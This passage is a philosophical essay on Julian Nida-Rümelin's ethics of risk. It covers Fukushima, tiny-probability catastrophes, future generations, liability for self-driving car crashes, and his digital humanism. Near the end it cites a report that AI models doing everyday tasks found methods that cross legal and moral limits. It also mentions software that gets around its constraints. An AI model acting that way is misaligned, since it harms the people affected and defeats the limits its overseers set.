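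Nida-Rümelin gives a different reason for reconsidering. He and his co-authors used Fukushima as the example in the afterword of *Risikoethik*, and he returned to it in a chapter of *Die Moral der Energiewende*, summarised by the book's editors, Ostheimer and Vogt (2014). He argues that the accident matters because it happened in a high-technology country, where the operator and regulators had ignored recognisable defects. The physical cause has little relevance to Germany, which does not expect a tsunami.

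Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose engineers calculate an accident risk of one in a million a year, assuming competent supervision. If there is a 1% chance that supervision fails, and the risk is then one in a thousand, the overall risk is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

That is eleven times the engineers' figure. A defender of the expected-value criterion can accept this correction, so the lesson about supervision does not depend on deontology.

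His other argument for Germany's exit from nuclear power rests on public opposition, which had risen sharply. He treats this opposition as a moral attitude that deserves weight, because it is wrong to expose people to danger against their will, and he concludes that the exit was justified. Taken literally, this argument would bring back the individual veto he had given up for collective decisions. It makes more sense to read him as saying that a refusal on this scale shows that the collective agreement has broken down. Even then, the argument is hard to reconcile with his demand in 2006 that a society's practice should not depend on swings in public opinion.

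In the same volume, the physicist Reiner Kümmel considers Germany's nuclear exit hasty. He argues that people had knowingly accepted the risk of Fukushima's poor protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and that German reactors posed no immediate danger. The first point supports Nida-Rümelin, who was worried precisely about known defects that nobody corrected. But Kümmel also warns of ecological and social harm from the exit, and the people who suffer that harm have not agreed to it either. To justify closing the reactors, Nida-Rümelin needs to compare these people with those the reactors put at risk.

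### A tiny probability of an immense loss

Supporters of expected value can use catastrophes to argue that even a minute probability outweighs everything else. They make this argument about asteroids, pandemics and superintelligence. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a programme against engineered viruses would reduce the probability of extinction by one in ten billion. The expected gain is:

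100,000,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 10,000 lives

Now suppose that the programme requires lethal experiments on 1,000 people. The argument for going ahead has four steps:

1. Each lost life, present or future, has a value on a common scale.
2. The values add up across people without limit.
3. The total counts in proportion to its probability, however small.
4. The option with the highest expected value is the right one, whoever pays for it.

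Since 10,000 exceeds 1,000, the experiments should proceed. If someone objects that the probability is a thousand times smaller, assuming a future population a thousand times larger restores the result. Wagner begins his thesis with the limiting case, Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal damnation outweighs every earthly advantage. The calculation stops being useful when the loss is infinite, because a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-two chance have the same infinite expected loss.

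Nida-Rümelin's principles imply a reply, although applying them to extinction is an inference. He can accept that every death is a harm and that probabilities matter. He rejects adding up gains and losses across people without limit to justify killing someone, and the claim that the highest total decides what is permissible. The 1,000 people have a right to life, so the experiments are wrong whether the expected gain is 10,000 lives or 10 billion.

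Nida-Rümelin can also condemn a catastrophic risk without adding up the expected harm. Suppose a company wants to run an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a city. Each resident would face ten times the yearly risk of death he gives for a healthy middle-aged person. Without the residents' agreement or a fair collective decision, the company would wrong each of them. Each would have the same complaint if the city had only ten inhabitants, so the objection doesn't require an estimate of the number of future people.

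This argument becomes weaker as the risk to each person shrinks. If the chance of killing everyone on Earth is one in ten billion, each person faces one ten-thousandth of the risk from lightning, and a theory based only on individual risks gives little reason to object. Such a theory also leaves out the difference between separate accidents and a common disaster. If each of eight billion people faces a one-in-a-million risk of death and the accidents are independent, about 8,000 people will die. If instead everyone lives or dies together, there is a one-in-a-million chance that nobody survives. Each person's ex ante risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

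Nida-Rümelin's work offers some grounds for distinguishing human extinction from other catastrophes. In 2021, he listed shared social practice and social cohesion among the things that risk minimisation must not endanger, and a disaster that killed everyone would end both. The collective right to life that he mentioned with some doubt in 1996 could also support the distinction. However, neither idea establishes how small the probability of extinction must be before a society may accept it.

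The tiny-probability argument can also arise where no right is at stake. If a state can spend leftover money on either asteroid detection or concert halls, Nida-Rümelin's constraints rule out neither. He says that people may minimise risk within the constraints, but this does not oblige them to give priority to the danger with the largest product of probability and loss. He therefore needs another basis for deciding how much to spend on remote dangers.

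### People who do not exist yet

Wagner calls future generations a blind spot in the 1996 account. Nida-Rümelin discusses whether people may impose a risk on living people who can agree or refuse, but someone born in 500 years can do neither. The omission matters particularly for nuclear waste, because half the plutonium remains after 24,000 years and about a thousandth after 240,000 years. The 2006 lecture mentions the half-life, but neither it nor the 2021 chapter on infection control gives a rule for protecting the people who will live with the waste.

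Contractualism can include future generations because its test can be what people could reasonably accept, even if they cannot vote. Rawls's veil of ignorance does this explicitly by hiding from people which generation they belong to. Someone who might be born near a leaking waste store would be unlikely to agree to rules that protected only the present. This extends Nida-Rümelin's approach, and he would have to say which decisions today's majority may make for people who can never overturn them.

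Extinction is a harder case than waste that poisons people in the distant future. The people poisoned will exist and will have rights that someone has violated. If humanity dies out, later generations never exist, and it is hard to say whose right to life has been infringed. A utilitarian can count their absence as a loss of 100 trillion lives. Nida-Rümelin can object on behalf of everyone who would be killed. He would need either the collective right he doubted or a reason that does not depend on rights to object to the loss of the generations after them.

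## Self-driving cars, digital humanism and advanced AI

Road traffic kills people every year, which makes it a less remote danger than a reactor accident or human extinction. Nida-Rümelin applies his theory to a machine most explicitly when he discusses these deaths. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask who should answer for a crash when nobody was driving. They assume that autonomous cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than the average driver, since otherwise the question would not arise. For a utilitarian, that assumption would largely settle whether to allow the cars. Nida-Rümelin needs a further argument, because he denies that saving several people can justify sacrificing one.

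### Lin's 4,000 new victims

The American philosopher Patrick Lin described the difficulty in the magazine Wired in 2013. Suppose autonomous cars halve the number of road deaths in the United States, from 32,000 a year to 16,000. Different cars on the road also mean different accidents, so some people will die who would otherwise have lived. The halving might come about like this:

32,000 − 20,000 saved + 4,000 new victims = 16,000

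Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that the objection would be very powerful if correct, because the state would have to forbid self-driving cars if allowing them meant sacrificing 4,000 people for 20,000 others.

They reply that Lin looks at the wrong moment, because whether a measure is in someone's interest depends on the probabilities at the time of the decision. In their example, a man has to travel from Egypt to South Africa, and a friend advises him to fly because it is safer than going by boat. The plane crashes, while a colleague who took the boat arrives safely, but the advice was still good. Similarly, someone may bleed to death because a glued-in windscreen delays the rescue, but that person still had reason to want one in the car.

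As an invented example, suppose 320 million people share the risk equally. Each has a 1 in 16,000 chance of being among the 20,000 saved and a 1 in 80,000 chance of being among the 4,000 new victims. Everyone's yearly risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. When the state decides, it is not asking any particular group of 4,000 people to die.

The reply holds only if no identifiable group's risk goes up, a condition Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin state openly. Suppose the cars' sensors are bad at recognising cyclists. Among 10 million cyclists, deaths rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, while among the other 310 million people they fall from 31,000 to 14,000. Total deaths are again 16,000, so the expected-value criterion ranks this policy equal to the first. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would see a major ethical problem, because the state would be doubling the cyclists' risk for the benefit of everyone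 else.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin do not show that real self-driving cars would meet the condition. A car that is safer than the average driver may be less safe than an unusually careful one, who would then benefit only if other people's cars became safe enough to make up the difference. They think even a 5% reduction in accidents would be a strong reason to promote the technology, but some groups could easily face more risk with so small an improvement. The test also needs a rule about which groups count, because with enough data officials could probably find some street or age group whose risk rises slightly.

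### Expected value within one life

The difference from the standard rule is easy to write down. If EVᵢ is the expected value of a policy for person *i*, the two tests are:

Total: EV₁ + EV₂ + … + EVₙ must rise.

Ex ante: no single EVᵢ may fall.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin define a prudent decision as one that maximises expected value for the person concerned. Nida-Rümelin thus permits within one person's life the same calculation that he forbids across people. In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) base this distinction on Rawls's idea of the separateness of persons. Someone may accept two hard years of study alongside a job because they will enjoy the results themselves, but nobody may impose those years on one person to benefit another, since no one lives both lives.

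This is hard to reconcile with his argument about the eighty statistical deaths a year in Germany. There he asked what the law would allow if officials knew which eighty people would die. If he asked the same about Lin's 4,000, he would have to reject autonomous cars, since no court would let officials sacrifice 4,000 identified people to save 20,000 others. In 2014 he and Hevelke called it a fallacy to judge a decision under uncertainty by its actual consequences. He cannot consistently treat the victims' identities as relevant only in the German case.

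He could reconcile the two by distinguishing between the benefits people get. Autonomous cars lower everyone's chance of dying. The technology that causes the eighty deaths raises everyone's chance of dying for an economic advantage, and he could require consent or a fair collective decision for that kind of exchange. This seems the best reading, but the 2014 definition refers to a person's interests in general, which include income. If everyone shared the economic advantage and thought it worth a one-in-a-million risk, the eighty deaths would also pass the ex ante test.

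Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test also permits the survival lottery, which Nida-Rümelin certainly rejects. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher John Harris devised in 1975, a computer draws the number of a healthy citizen whenever two or more patients need organs, and doctors kill that citizen to save them. Everyone's ex ante risk falls, because each member of the society is more likely to receive an organ than to lose their life for one. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) use the lottery against Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who derive a rule of minimising harm from the self-interest of people who don't know what position they will have in a crash. The lottery also shows that the test cannot be sufficient, so Nida-Rümelin has to add his ban on deliberately sacrificing someone.

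That ban makes allowing the cars and programming them separate questions. A state that allows the cars doesn't select a victim, but an engineer who programs a car to swerve onto the pavement and hit one pedestrian to save three passengers does, even without knowing the pedestrian's name.

Hübner and White would minimise harm only among the people involved in a crash and give special protection to the uninvolved. They leave open who counts as uninvolved. The term could mean anyone the car would miss if it kept its course, or anyone who has not entered traffic and may expect to be safe. A driver in the next lane is uninvolved on the first definition but not on the second.

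Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are stricter and forbid any program that weighs one life against another, or against 17 injuries. They also think harm minimisation is unfair. If six people walk into the road without looking, a car that minimises injuries may hit a careful pedestrian on the pavement to avoid them. If cars steered towards the best-protected vehicle, buyers would have a reason to choose a less safe car.

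These are good objections to harm minimisation, but they don't give engineers an alternative. Hübner and White point out that a car will react somehow to an unavoidable crash, whether or not anyone has planned its reaction. A rule such as "brake, and never steer towards a bystander" would comply with the ban, but it wouldn't settle what the car should do when every available path leads to someone with an equal right to be spared.

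Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld try to avoid the problem by claiming that assistance systems can provide all the safety benefits. If that were true, the 2014 argument for promoting autonomous cars would lose its main premise. But they give no accident data for the claim, and assistance systems leave a human driver in charge. Hübner and White cite an American survey that attributed the critical reason for 94% of crashes to the driver.

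### Who pays for a crash

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry that making manufacturers pay for every crash would stop them from developing self-driving cars, a technology that saves lives. Full liability seems natural, since manufacturers design the car and its software, but Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit it. They would not abolish it, because a company that never pays has less reason to improve its cars. A company that knowingly sells a dangerous design, as Ford did with the Pinto, would get no protection.

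Another option is to require the user to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this duty as a plausible interim solution for as long as it saves lives, but they doubt that it can last. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had on average one accident with injuries every 1.46 million kilometres. If autonomous cars have one every 2 million kilometres, a person who travels 15,000 kilometres a year can expect one about every 133 years. Few people can stay alert for something so rare, and some will override the system when it is right. Once users typically cannot prevent a crash, a state that blames a user for one publicly says something false about that person. Following the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this defamation.

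Users are still responsible for knowingly taking part in a practice that endangers others, so they should all share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to distance travelled. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject charging only the user whose car crashes, since that person did the same as all the others and was merely unlucky. Sharing the costs fits the ex ante test well, because people pay for the risk they impose, whatever harm follows.

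In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen objects that someone can be blameless and still be the right person to bear a risk. In his example, Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control. It can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or plunge into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to use a car and knew that it might endanger someone, whereas Janey did nothing comparable. Kauppinen concludes that programmers should by default direct the larger share of the risk towards the user. Kauppinen also suggests that, because Jerry's responsibility is slight, the car could choose between the two paths with set probabilities.

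Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin hold users responsible for the risk as a group. Kauppinen takes them to deny that users are responsible, but the sentence he quotes is about charging one unlucky user for everything. His objection still holds, because insurance can spread the financial cost of an accident over millions of people, but not Janey's death. Nida-Rümelin's own distinction between risks that people choose and risks that others force on them is a reason to protect her.

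### What he says about AI

Cars are one application of what Nida-Rümelin calls digital humanism, the position that digital technology should serve human authorship and responsibility, and that software is not a person. His essay *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* sets out his reasons. He rejects "strong AI", the view that there is no difference in kind between computation and thought, using an example from the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker in a closed room follows rules for matching Chinese symbols and returns perfect answers without understanding a word. He argues that a computer likewise simulates thinking without thinking. He also rejects "weak AI", the view that computers could in principle simulate all human thought, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the claim that deterministic machines could not produce genuine innovation.

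The case against weak AI has become less convincing. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system of a certain strength can prove every truth of arithmetic, but this does not show that human mathematicians can do better. The Humanistischer Pressedienst reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that an AI had solved hundreds of the most demanding mathematical problems by October 2026. Searle's argument concerns understanding rather than performance, so it is unaffected, but it also puts no limit on what software can do.

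Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that there is no argument in principle that feelings and intentions require biological material, and that they cannot rule out mental states in future systems. But they consider it a mystification to say that today's software perceives and decides.

Of the chapters Nida-Rümelin wrote with Weidenfeld, the one on optimisation comes closest to his ethics of risk. An engineer gives a system one function that values outcomes and another that assigns them probabilities, and the system selects the option with the highest expected value. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call this "Digital Utilitarianism". Their example is VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot*, which tries to save humanity from itself by confining people to their homes and having those who fight back shot. They argue that it would not help to have the system maximise profit or the preservation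 of nature instead of happiness, because any such system would still offset one person's loss with another's gain.

*Digital Humanism* concludes that no algorithm can replace moral deliberation. But Nida-Rümelin's earlier ethics of risk permits optimisation within constraints, and software can follow some constraints without deliberating. A navigation program can exclude a closed road without understanding why it is closed. The earlier theory therefore offers engineers more than *Digital Humanism* does, though it gives them no reassurance about a system that finds a way around its constraints.

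Nida-Rümelin says much less about catastrophic AI. He and Weidenfeld mention the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking that machines could surpass humans and turn against them. They distance themselves from "apocalyptics" because they trust human reason, and from euphoric believers in technology because they see limits to what technology can do. This resembles his stance on nuclear power, but trusting human reason does not show how likely a catastrophe is. They neither estimate that probability nor ask what probability people could reasonably accept.

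Nida-Rümelin does not invoke his risk ethics in discussing these topics. The 2014 paper on cars cites *Risikoethik*, but the chapters on optimisation and cars in *Digital Humanism* and the essay on the limits of AI do not. Yet a catastrophe caused by AI would fit his definition of a risk, since human action can influence it.

His demands for regulation mainly concern accountability. He and Weidenfeld want laws that redefine companies' responsibility for digital products so that companies cannot evade it. They also want companies to have to disclose whether a customer is dealing with a person or with software, and they want a basic right to speak to a real person. In an interview that London Speaker Bureau announced in *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), he described AI systems as "plagiarism machines without sources". That phrase hardly fits software that solves open problems. He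 is not hostile to the technology, though, and in the title of a 2025 chapter he calls his view the paradox of an AI-friendly position against AI.

### Harm without a person

Denying that software is a person is meant to stop companies and officials from saying that the system made the decision, but it does not make the system less dangerous. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld themselves describe a case in which an employee of an insurance company misunderstood a customer's agreement and entered it wrongly. For weeks the company's software took money from the customer's account, and when the customer blocked the payments, it sent letters threatening legal action. Nobody at the company wanted this, and it ended only when the customer reached a person by phone.

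More capable systems can do harm in the same way. The Humanistischer Pressedienst also reported in October 2026 that AI models carrying out everyday tasks were finding methods that cross legal and moral limits. It makes no difference to the person harmed whether the model had an intention or only simulated one. People who think a program is harmless because it has no will may take fewer precautions.

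Holding humans responsible can reduce risk by giving them a reason to be careful, but only if they have some control. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's point about the idle car user applies here too. If a company makes an employee responsible for software that works faster than anyone can check, it will end up blaming them for harm they could not prevent. The people who decided to use the system must then bear the responsibility. They can pay into a common fund for car crashes, but a fund cannot remedy a disaster that kills a large part of the population, so someone has to decide beforehand whether that risk is permissible at all.

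### An illustration

An invented case, not taken from his work, can show how his theory would answer that question. Suppose an AI system would greatly speed up medical research in a country of 80 million people but expose everyone there to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death over ten years, or 80,000 expected deaths. Over the same period, the new treatments would prevent 240,000 deaths. In one version of the case, everyone benefits equally from the treatments, and in the other, only 10 million people can get them.

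| | Gains shared by all | Gains for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 160,000 fewer | 160,000 fewer |
| Risk to those who get the treatments | falls by 2 in 1,000 | falls by 23 in 1,000 |
| Risk to everyone else | nobody is left out | rises by 1 in 1,000 for 70 million people |

Both versions pass the expected-value criterion, which does not distinguish between them. Only the first passes the ex ante test, because the second puts 70 million people in the position of the cyclists.

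Even the first version needs some form of consent. Nida-Rümelin says that a measure can be in someone's interest and still be wrong to impose, as with stopping a smoker from smoking. Since requiring consent from all 80 million people would give each of them a veto, he would turn to a fair collective decision. Reasonable people might well agree, provided the gains really reach each of them. The treatments might lower the risk to healthy twenty-year-olds by only 0.5 in 1,000, in which case their overall risk would rise. The country would also have to explain why it accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from software, a hundred times what German officials once treated as the limit for people living near a reactor. The fall in everyone's overall risk could be a good explanation, but not if a safer system would deliver the same treatments a few years later.

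In the second version, the 10 million can accept the danger for themselves but not for the other 70 million. A vote would not change this, even if the beneficiaries were a majority, because Nida-Rümelin's conditions protect individual rights against simple majorities. The beneficiaries could share the treatments so that everyone gained, which would turn the second version into the first. If they offered money instead, each of the other 70 million would have to decide for themselves whether it was worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.
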